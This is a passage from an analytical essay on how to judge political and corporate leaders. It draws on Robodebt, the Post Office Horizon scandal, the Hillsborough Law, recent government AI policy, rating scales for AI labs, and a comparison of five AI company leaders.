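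Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 a person in a county went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes, but Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. On those figures, a president who spent $27,000 on preparedness instead of relief would prevent about $400,000 of damage in the long run, without a detectable gain in votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

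Impatience doesn't fully explain this result, because voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Relief won votes only when it was paid to individuals, not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. The $15 figure is an average, so it may overstate the value of the next project if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones.

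Voters may care about preparedness without noticing who funds it. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* describes a national survey experiment in which the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. If so, a leader could win some credit by telling people what the government had done. However, people can support preparedness in a survey without giving anything up, whereas in an election they have to weigh it against many other issues.

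The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels make a harsher criticism, that voters punish leaders for bad luck. Their best-known example comes from July 1916, when sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Achen and Bartels calculated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November because of the attacks. They also estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too wet or too dry.

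Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the shark result in 2018. They matched fatal shark attacks throughout American history with county votes from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect. They also found that the New Jersey result became much weaker when they analysed it in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels replied that most shark attacks are a poor comparison, because the 1916 attacks ruined a summer's tourist trade and people wanted the government to help.

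Fowler and Hall have the stronger argument about sharks, since one election in one state is very little evidence, but their study doesn't settle whether voters punish leaders for droughts and floods. Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage had no significant effect on the president's vote once they accounted for spending. Their estimate was slightly negative, though, and roughly doubled in size when they counted only damage from the year before the election.

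The more serious problem for high-stakes technology is that voters don't reward prevention. A president who makes an AI company correct a dangerous fault before release may prevent a disaster without voters hearing about it. Elections give leaders little reason to do this, so independent auditors need to publish what each government has done to prepare. A leader who spends money on prevention anyway, and accepts becoming less popular, gives good evidence of their motives.

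### Leaders who face no free elections

An unelected leader owes people the same care and honesty as an elected one, because these duties come from having power over others, however the leader acquired it. Such leaders fall short on accountability. Senior colleagues can sometimes remove a dictator, as the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but the people the dictator harms cannot.

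Some of these leaders inherited their political system, so a fair critic should also ask whether they have made it more or less accountable. In 2018, under Xi Jinping, China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. This removed one of the few formal limits on how long a Chinese leader could hold an office, although Xi's more powerful post as head of the Communist Party never had a term limit.

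Leaders who punish criticism also make worse decisions. In 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote privately to Mao Zedong about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the country quickly. Mao dismissed Peng and began a purge of people with similar doubts. Frightened local officials kept exaggerating their harvests, the state kept taking grain that villages needed, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Sen's claim is compatible with the finding that voters overlook less visible kinds of prevention, because famines are hard to hide from voters and journalists.

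A leader who jails critics can't claim that the public's silence shows consent. Outsiders should also treat figures from that leader's government as unverified, as they would a company's unreviewed safety report.

### Robodebt

Democracies can also act on bad evidence. From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while receiving welfare. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system took a person's income for a whole tax year, divided it equally among 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

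Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The system would spread their earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat them as having hidden income while on benefits. They would then have to disprove this, sometimes for work done years earlier, or repay the money.

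Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". In early 2015, the department told Human Services that the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, approved further work on the proposal on 20 February. The proposal document that reached a cabinet committee on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

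Warnings continued after the launch. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, says he raised the alarm with ministers and the Ombudsman as early as 2016, after hearing from distressed constituents (Wilkie (2023), in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*). The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry and concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled his investigation. The government did not stop raising debts solely by averaging until November 2019, after its own Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the method were unlawful.

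By then the scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS. RNZ (2023) reports that more than half a million people were affected, and that some took out loans or sold their cars to pay debts they did not owe. Two mothers told the Royal Commission into the scheme that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for money.

The government cancelled the debts and repaid the money, but few individuals suffered serious consequences. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former public servants broke their code of conduct a total of 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including a failure to make sure anyone sought legal advice.

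The Royal Commission also referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which at first declined to investigate them. The body had to reconsider after an inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026, it found that Wilson and Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. It didn't refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions the two had made to its investigators. The Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026) complains that no minister has been held accountable.

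Morrison's case shows why a finding about corruption doesn't settle whether someone led well. The Royal Commission found that Morrison was warned that averaging would need a change in the law, that he did nothing to make sure it happened, and that part of his evidence was untrue. Morrison, who was prime minister by the time the averaging ended, rejected the findings against him. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption body blamed failings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that their advice was misleading.

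If the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme was right about what Morrison had read and understood, he fell below the minimum for care, whether or not he was honest. A minister who reads in February that a plan needs a new law should ask in March why the plan no longer mentions one. This holds even though Morrison's officials failed him and the plan was one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio. The commission recommended that new policy proposals include any legal advice about whether they need a new law, so that the rest of the cabinet can ask about it too.

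### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, the state-owned British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in Horizon could make it look as if money was missing from a branch, and the Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, make up the difference. It prosecuted about 700 people itself, and cases brought by other authorities took the number of convictions above 900.

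Sir Wyn Williams, who led the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that its data were accurate. For years it also denied that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, even though they were able to.

Subpostmasters had been complaining from the start. Alan Bates, who lost his branch in 2003, organised a campaign, and the magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven cases in 2009. In 2010, the minister for postal affairs, Ed Davey, refused to meet Bates at first but later agreed. Davey has since said that the Post Office lied to him and that he regrets not asking tougher questions. In 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for the prosecution without disclosing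 faults he knew about. The Post Office didn't pass this advice on to the people it had convicted, and kept fighting subpostmasters in court until it lost in 2019.

Many victims lost their homes, businesses or reputations, and some went to prison. Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result, and that about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning convictions. The government has paid out more than £1 billion. The King removed an honour from Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, who apologised at the inquiry but denied taking part in a cover-up and said colleagues had not told her important facts. When Williams published his report, nobody from the Post Office or Fujitsu had stood trial over the scandal.

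In both scandals, a public body treated a computer's output as proof and left the accused to show it was wrong. Subpostmasters had very little chance of doing so, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical evidence, and the English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. Ministers were in a better position to find out whether Horizon worked, but they asked the Post Office, much as Blue Bell's directors relied on managers to tell them about food safety.

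The government described the Post Office as operating at arm's length. That can be a good reason for ministers to stay out of everyday business, but it was a poor reason not to order an independent check when people were going to prison. Xavier argues that a government can't shift its responsibility to the public onto suppliers. It can't shift that responsibility onto a company it owns, either.

The faulty prosecutions continued under three prime ministers. None of them could have been expected to inspect branch accounts, so it would be unfair to blame them for each conviction. But they did control who could investigate public bodies, what those bodies had to disclose and whether complaints could reach someone independent. A head of government is responsible for leaving these protections unchanged after learning that they are failing.

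### The Seven Principles and a duty of candour

In 1995, before Britain had Horizon, a committee under the judge Lord Nolan published a standard for public officials called the Seven Principles of Public Life: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. Most have a counterpart among the criteria for good leaders. For example, selflessness concerns motives and objectivity concerns the quality of decisions. The principles did not protect the subpostmasters, because they gave nobody the power to inspect an organisation's files.

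The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would give the principles more legal force. It is usually called the Hillsborough Law, after the football stadium where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. In 2012, an independent inquiry found that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans (Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*).

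The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describes a duty of candour towards public inquiries and coroners' investigations. Officials who think they have relevant information would have to come forward without being asked. Once the investigation directed them to help, they would have to disclose evidence promptly, correct errors and not favour their own position. Anyone who broke the duty in order to obstruct an investigation could go to prison for up to two years. The duty could also cover private contractors, such as a company that supplies faulty software in a case like Horizon.

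Public authorities would also have to adopt codes of ethics based on the Seven Principles, with disciplinary penalties for breaking them. A new offence of misleading the public would carry up to two years in prison. It would cover significant or repeated dishonesty that caused or could have caused harm and fell well below what the office requires. One of the ministry's examples is a department that covers up a policy's harmful consequences. Courts would treat a minister's unprepared remark in an interview less severely than a formal statement.

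The Bill would have the most effect after a disaster, once an inquiry has begun. The subpostmasters needed the truth years earlier, while courts were still convicting them. The Robodebt officials misled an ombudsman, and the notes do not list investigations by British ombudsmen among those the duty covers, although ministers could extend it to other investigations. The codes of ethics and the offence of misleading the public would apply earlier, and might have made the Post Office's executives more careful about what they told the press.

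Westminster Brief's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* records a House of Lords debate in which a speaker asked why the bill's offence of misleading the public would not apply to members of either House. The exclusion has a reasonable defence, since a government could use prosecutions to silence its opponents, and courts are badly placed to judge political arguments. But ministers make many of their most important statements in Parliament, so Parliament itself needs to punish deliberate deception there.

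The longest dispute was over how the duty should apply to the intelligence services. It delayed the Bill for months before MPs approved it unanimously on 14 July 2026 (Markson (2026), in *Duty of candour*). Under the approved version, intelligence officers would give secret information to the head of their service, who would have to pass it to the inquiry or apply for restrictions on its disclosure. This is a sensible way to combine secrecy with an honest account, as long as the head of the service has nothing to hide.

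The Bill was still in the House of Lords in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*. JUSTICE, a law reform charity that supports the Bill, lists a briefing for a further Lords stage in December on its page *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*. The duty the Bill describes remains a proposal until the Bill becomes law.

### Recent government decisions on AI

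People often call a leader bad when they mean that they dislike the leader's policy. A critic can check for this by imagining that the leader had reached the critic's preferred policy in the same way. If the critic would then have no objection, the disagreement is about policy. For example, someone who wants strict regulation of AI may criticize a president for rejecting it without looking at the evidence. That critic should object just as much to a president who imposed it without looking at the evidence.

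On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later, he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

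Trump's stated reason, competition with China, is a version of the race argument. Reasonable people disagree about how much regulation would slow American companies. Critics such as Senator Bernie Sanders think the danger is an emergency that justifies a pause. This dispute is mostly about policy. In recent polls, most Americans are closer to the critics on the pace of development.

Trump shouldn't be faulted for changing his mind either, and a leader who takes a risk more seriously as evidence accumulates deserves credit. But a president who calls a danger a hoax discourages officials from preparing for it, so he should explain to the public what he has learned since. Trump hasn't done that in any of these remarks. The task force's powers will be better evidence than his speeches of whether he has changed course. He has if it can require tests or stop a release, but little beyond his tone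 may have changed if it can only advise.

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The government argued that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and that the military can't depend on a supplier that might object during an operation.

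The first part of that argument is strong. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a government is entitled to buy from a company whose terms it prefers. Critics objected mainly to the supply-chain label, which pressured military contractors to drop Anthropic too. They said the label was meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, not for an American company in a contract dispute. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

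Ending the contract was therefore a policy choice that people can dislike without calling it bad leadership. Using state power to punish a company for saying no would be an abuse under any policy, even one the critics liked. Those early rulings did not finally decide whether the government had done that.

On 16 October, China proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

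A sceptic could reply that the controls look better designed to protect China's position against the United States than to prevent misuse, since foreign criminals could still use a restricted model through a website and officials would have wide discretion over which companies may export. The ministry can fairly answer the first point that a company can monitor and block users of a model on its own computers, but cannot control a copy that someone else runs. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips for similar reasons, so a critic who calls one government's controls selfish should apply the same test to the other's.

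The policy alone is therefore not evidence that China's leaders are bad. The weakness is in accountability, because a Chinese company that thinks officials used the rules to favour a rival can't expect an independent court to decide the matter, and journalists who investigate the decision take a serious risk.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties in the EU's AI Act for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in decisions about welfare benefits. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but under the proposal most would start by December 2027 at the latest. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business. More than 100 civil society groups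 had criticized the wider package of changes as a historic rollback of digital rights.

The Commission announced the change before the deadline, gave a reason that outsiders could check, and needed the agreement of an elected parliament. That is a much better way to abandon a commitment than delaying without explanation, as some AI companies have done. Whether the benefit to business justified the burden on others is a policy question. That burden falls partly on people who, like the victims of Robodebt, can't choose which system judges their welfare claims. A careful government would protect them in the meantime, for example by giving them the right to have a person check the decision before they have to repay any money.

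## Combining the criteria into a verdict

Few corporate or government leaders do equally well on every criterion. A chief executive might study the safety tests carefully, want little for themselves, and still tell the board less than it needs to know. Anyone judging this person has to decide whether the strengths can make up for the weakness.

### Averages and minimums

A simple way to combine criteria is to score each one and take the average. Suppose a board scores two chief executives from 0 to 10.

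| Criterion | Carol | David |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of decisions | 6 | 9 |
| Motives | 6 | 7 |
| Honesty | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 6 | 5 |
| Interests of affected people | 6 | 7 |
| **Average** | **6** | **6** |

Carol is adequate at everything. David makes excellent decisions but hid a bad test result from the board. They have the same average because good performance on one component of an average can fully compensate for poor performance on another (Caperna, 2023, *Aggregation methods*, European Commission training slides).

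If the board sets a minimum of 5 for honesty, David fails regardless of his other scores. A minimum makes sense when strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Mazziotta and Pareto (2018) give the example of a country that can't make up for a shortage of hospital beds by having more doctors. Similarly, David's good decisions don't help directors who have to make their own decision using false information. His other scores may also be too high, because the board learned about much of his work from him.

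The board could compromise by giving honesty three times the weight of each other criterion. David's average would fall to 4.9, but he could get back to 6 by gaining eight points on the other criteria without becoming more honest. Another compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. It penalises very low scores more heavily than an ordinary average does, but David still gets 5.4 and would pass if the pass mark were 5.

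Minimums have a cost too, because a single wrong score can fail a good leader. Suppose Carol really does meet every minimum, but the board has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing her on each criterion. If the errors are independent, the chance that she fails at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent.

With 20 criteria it would be 64 per cent. A standard should therefore have few minimums, and a board should re-examine a failing score before acting on it. Averages are still useful for choosing between leaders who meet every minimum, because a great strength can then reasonably offset a mild weakness.

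### Which criteria need a minimum

A criterion needs a minimum standard if a leader's weakness in it would put someone in serious danger and other people can't make up for it. A chief executive who speaks badly in public can send a colleague, so public speaking needs no minimum. But honesty does, because when only the chief executive knows about a failed test, nobody else can disclose it.

Care in making decisions also needs a minimum standard, because experts who explain the test results can't make an executive listen. Accountability needs one too, because a leader who takes power away from the people who could stop them removes the protection against all their other faults. A leader must also find out who is in danger, since people abroad may not know that a decision affects them.

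Leaders' motives must meet a minimum standard, but failing it should seldom decide a verdict alone. A board can rarely prove that an executive took a risk for private profit, and it usually has better evidence of what the executive did. The necessity criterion applies only when a leader has broken another duty. If the leader's excuse passes the tests of necessity, alternatives, reluctance, disclosure and acceptance of consequences, breaking that duty does not put the leader below the minimum.

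A leader is bad if they fall seriously or repeatedly below a minimum, so a board also has to decide how to weigh failures. Three small lapses in ten decisions are much worse than three in a thousand. A lapse that follows a warning about the same fault counts for more than an unrelated one, because the leader can no longer claim not to have known.

Concealment makes any failure worse because it adds dishonesty to the original fault and suggests there are other faults nobody has found. If outsiders discover one in five of the lapses a leader hides, each discovery suggests about four more that are still hidden. A lapse the leader reports voluntarily gives no such reason for suspicion.

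Repairing a fault counts in a leader's favour, especially if the repair comes before anyone has exposed the fault. OpenAI withdrew its threat to former employees' shares only after the threat had been exposed. The best repairs make the fault harder to repeat. David, for example, could let the safety team send its results straight to the directors. But repair shouldn't cancel a serious failure, or leaders could lie whenever they thought they could make amends later.

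### Whether a successor would be better

Deciding that a leader is probably bad doesn't settle whether to remove them, because somebody has to take over. Suppose a bad leader would cost a company and the public 100, changing leaders costs 5, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the present leader is bad. If the likely successor has a 20 per cent chance of being bad, replacement reduces the expected harm by 10, which is worth paying 5 for. If the successor's chance is 27 per cent, it reduces the harm by only 3, and the board should keep the present leader. In general, replacement pays when

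(*p* − *s*) × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the present leader is bad, *s* is the successor's chance, *H* is the harm a bad leader does and *C* is the cost of the change.

Boards can easily misjudge *s*. They know the present leader's faults in detail, but may know a candidate mainly from interviews, where charming people do well. The successor will also face the same investors and competitors, and perhaps the same pay scheme. If those pressures made the present leader reckless, *s* may be almost as high as *p*, and the board would do better to change the incentives.

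Leaders can exploit this calculation by making themselves hard to replace, even though this weakens the company. An executive might drive out capable deputies, or keep the company's relationships with its investors personal. If this raises the damage from a change of leader from 5 to 15, even the successor with a 20 per cent chance of being bad is no longer worth appointing. OpenAI's directors saw how great the damage from a change could be in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave with Sam Altman. A board should treat deliberate entrenchment as a failure of accountability, and should keep a successor ready.

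The calculation also leaves out how the board's decision affects other leaders. If a board never dismisses executives who are hard to replace, executives have a reason to make themselves hard to replace. If seeing a dishonest executive dismissed would make the successor behave better, and this reduced the successor's chance of being bad from 27 to 22 per cent, the gain from replacement would be 8 and replacement would be the better choice after all.

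A bad leader is still unacceptable even when the alternatives are worse. A board that keeps one for that reason should take the most dangerous decisions away from them and start looking for someone better.

### What existing scales measure

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out one of several published ways to grade AI developers. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the scale in 2017, when a researcher asked him what a good project would look like. It grades projects on trustworthy command, the ability to keep research secret, security against theft, commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how hard AI is to control, and sufficient resources. Each dimension has levels running from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", and three also have an "excellent" level. For example, security is token if strangers can't wander through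 the building, and adequate if a major government couldn't quietly steal the code without unusual effort.

Yudkowsky's scale works by minimums. He draws a sharp line below "adequate", and says that if a project with adequate secrecy merges with a weaker one, the result is inadequate. But some of his levels depend on his predictions about AI, such as that a leak could quickly destroy the world. Outsiders also can't easily apply his criterion for understanding AI, because he wrote that getting the required understanding essentially meant trusting either him or his colleague Nate Soares, and that he had no clear instructions for how anyone else could acquire it.

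The scale also gives too much power to one person. It protects the world from a reckless board, but not from a technical leader who is wrong. In an adequate project, the technical leader has "effectively unlimited political capital", and the board would not object if the technical leadership had prepared to erase the AI in case the board decided to publish it.

Eli Tyre, in *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, lists conditions that are easier to check. The company must be seriously preparing to pause, and its executives must say so in most of their interviews. New employees must hear that a pause could destroy the value of their shares. The people who decide when to pause should understand the technology and own no shares. The company also needs strong security, a reputation for being honest and keeping its commitments, and a record of admitting and correcting mistakes.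 Its judgement must be good but need not be perfect, and it may keep trade secrets.

Tyre chose not to say whether any existing company met the conditions. One reader guessed that all the leading companies would fail every one, though Anthropic could argue for partial credit on a few. Another objected that people who have spent years building ever larger systems, and would get rich by continuing, are badly placed to stop and do safety research. The list partly addresses this by giving the decision to people without shares, but a board can't easily change what its staff want. The conditions also reflect Tyre's belief that a pause will probably become necessary, so anyone who disagrees would need a different list.

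*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the written safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". The overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Most companies could improve a lot by borrowing from each other, since a policy that matched the best existing one on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

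The overall scores are averages. Comparing them with each company's worst group score shows how much the method matters.

| Company | Overall score | Lowest group score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% (analysing risks) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% (analysing risks) |
| Meta | 21% | 15% (governance) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% (governance) |
| xAI | 16% | 5% (reducing risks) |

Anthropic is slightly ahead on the average because of its high governance score, but OpenAI is ahead if only the weakest group counts. Neither result shows which company behaves better. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they take documents at face value and may overrate a company that doesn't keep its promises. Their assessment of Anthropic predates the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, an AI company that came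 third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Meta ranked above Google DeepMind in the scoring by Stelling and colleagues but below it here, because the index also counts things like safety research and testing.

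The index averages its six areas too. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helps offset its D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. If a company needed at least a C in every area, all nine would fail, since none scored above D+ for existential safety. That result wouldn't help a customer choose between them, but it would show a regulator that the whole industry has the same dangerous gap. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concluded from the index that voluntary safety promises have begun to erode before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

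Companies can score better on some indicators by agreeing with the organization that grades them. The Future of Life Institute considers whether a company answered its survey, and whether its staff or leaders endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute itself supports. An executive could reasonably oppose that prohibition and still be careful. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, so these two may have had little effect.

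The index compares companies' documents with their conduct. It gave Meta's whistleblowing policy an average of 4.7 out of 10, close to OpenAI's 5.4, but the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing its agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams. It also records a Google DeepMind engineer's claim that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

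As evidence of current harms, the reviewers cite a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, reports that people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors, and lawsuits that blame chatbots for deaths, including cases involving OpenAI and Google. New evidence has emerged since June. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

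A company's grade is only a rough guide to its leader. The reviewers noticed a gap between Demis Hassabis's warnings and the conduct of Google, which they called largely uncooperative on policy. We can't tell from the grade whether Hassabis argued against Google's position and lost, or agreed with it. Elon Musk has much more control over his company, so we can learn more about him from its failures. A new chief executive starts with a grade based on a predecessor's decisions.

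A high grade can also leave the most important question about a leader unanswered. The Future of Life Institute reports that an interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic had played a part in an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not break Anthropic's limits because a person made the final decision. He was honest to admit he did not know, but to judge his care, a board would need to know what he did beforehand to make sure he could find out, and what he has done since.

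### Bias in the judge

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that when army officers rated their men, the marks for physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than the qualities plausibly could be. This is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves the marks for others. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched a lecturer with a foreign accent behave either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw him act warmly liked his accent and appearance, while most of those who saw him act coldly found them irritating.

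An executive who writes thoughtful essays about AI's dangers may benefit in the same way. The essays are some evidence of candour, but they don't show who can remove the executive. The effect also works in reverse, so people who find Musk offensive may too readily believe that his company's tests are careless.

Loyalty to one's own side is another source of bias. In experiments published in 2003, Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare policy. When the students knew which party supported the policy, they mostly followed their own party, and the policy's content made almost no difference. AI companies have loyal customers, employees and investors too, and some safety campaigners have a favourite company. Minimums make it easier to act on this bias, because a judge can search for the one criterion that a disliked leader fails and ignore it for everyone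 else.

A judge can reduce these biases by assessing every leader on one criterion before moving on to the next. Swapping the names also helps. Someone who excuses OpenAI for taking weeks to tell Australia about a breach should ask whether they would excuse Meta for the same delay.

Writing down in advance what would change one's mind makes it harder to adjust the standard later. A critic of Altman might write that they would drop the charge about the safety board if OpenAI's records showed that a lawyer had told him the model could skip the board's review. A defender of Amodei might write that they would lose confidence if Anthropic's own conditions for a delay were met and the company carried on anyway. Someone who distrusts Musk or Mark Zuckerberg could name a step that would reassure them, such as giving an outside body the power to stop a release. An admirer of Hassabis could write what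 they would think if he approved a release over his safety team's written objection.

The conditions should be realistic and have a date for checking them. A critic who would trust Altman only if every former colleague withdrew their complaints runs no real risk of having to change the verdict. Nobody can foresee all the relevant evidence, so a judge may still respond to something unexpected, but should explain why it matters and apply the same reasoning to other leaders.

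### The same questions for five leaders

The table compares the leaders one question at a time. "Documented" means a public record, the company or credible reporting establishes the fact, which may count for or against the leader. "Disputed" means an accusation or interpretation remains unsettled. "Unknown" means the available evidence isn't enough to answer the question.

| Question | Altman (OpenAI) | Amodei (Anthropic) | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Zuckerberg (Meta) | Musk (SpaceXAI) |
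|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the company delayed work to improve safety? | **Documented:** delayed a launch and paused training | **Documented:** postponed a training run by at least six weeks | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| What does the leader stand to gain? | **Disputed:** he reports a tiny indirect stake; others allege hidden interests | **Documented:** a very large shareholding, with a revocable pledge to give away 80% | **Unknown** | **Documented:** owns the shares that control Meta | **Documented:** owns about 5 billion SpaceX shares |
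| Has the leader misled colleagues about safety? | **Disputed:** Mira Murati testified that he told her something untrue; he says he is honest | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Has the company weakened or missed a safety commitment? | **Documented:** announced an exception that depends on competitors | **Documented:** dropped its promise to pause, and announced it | **Disputed:** politicians say a late safety report broke a promise; Google says it kept its commitments | **Disputed:** reviewers say it weakened its promise to pause | **Documented:** missed its own deadline without a public explanation |
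| Has the company silenced or punished critics on its staff? | **Documented:** threatened leavers' shares, then withdrew the threat | **Documented:** had some leavers sign secret agreements, then dropped them | **Disputed:** an engineer alleges unfair dismissal; Google disputes his account | **Documented:** enforces an agreement against a former executive | **Unknown** |
| Can anyone remove the leader? | **Documented:** the board can, but staff and investors defeated its attempt in 2023 | **Disputed:** the board can, but founders and employees may be able to overrule the Trust | **Documented:** Alphabet can | **Documented:** the board can on paper, but he has the votes to replace it | **Documented:** the board can on paper, but he has the votes to replace it |
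| Have the company's products seriously harmed people? | **Disputed:** eight states allege that ChatGPT harms minors | **Unknown:** whether Claude played a part in the school strike | **Disputed:** lawsuits blame chatbots for deaths | **Documented:** a jury finding over children's safety | **Disputed:** reports of sexual images of minors |
| Has the leader supported slowing the race? | **Documented:** agreed with Amodei | **Documented:** called for it | **Documented:** called it the right direction | **Unknown** | **Documented:** agreed with Amodei |

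Counting the cells would not produce a fair ranking. The questions aren't equally important, and some concern the company more than the person. The leaders have also faced very different amounts of scrutiny. Altman has faced a trial, a law firm's review and a long press investigation, so the public knows more about accusations against him. Nobody has questioned the other four under oath about whether they misled colleagues over a safety check. An "unknown" is therefore neither a clean record nor a reason for suspicion.

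The gaps are most useful as a list of questions to ask next. Alphabet's board could ask Hassabis who at Google DeepMind can stop a release without its executives' agreement, since the Future of Life Institute could not find out. Directors at Meta and SpaceX could ask Zuckerberg and Musk the same question, though they can't dismiss either man for refusing to answer.
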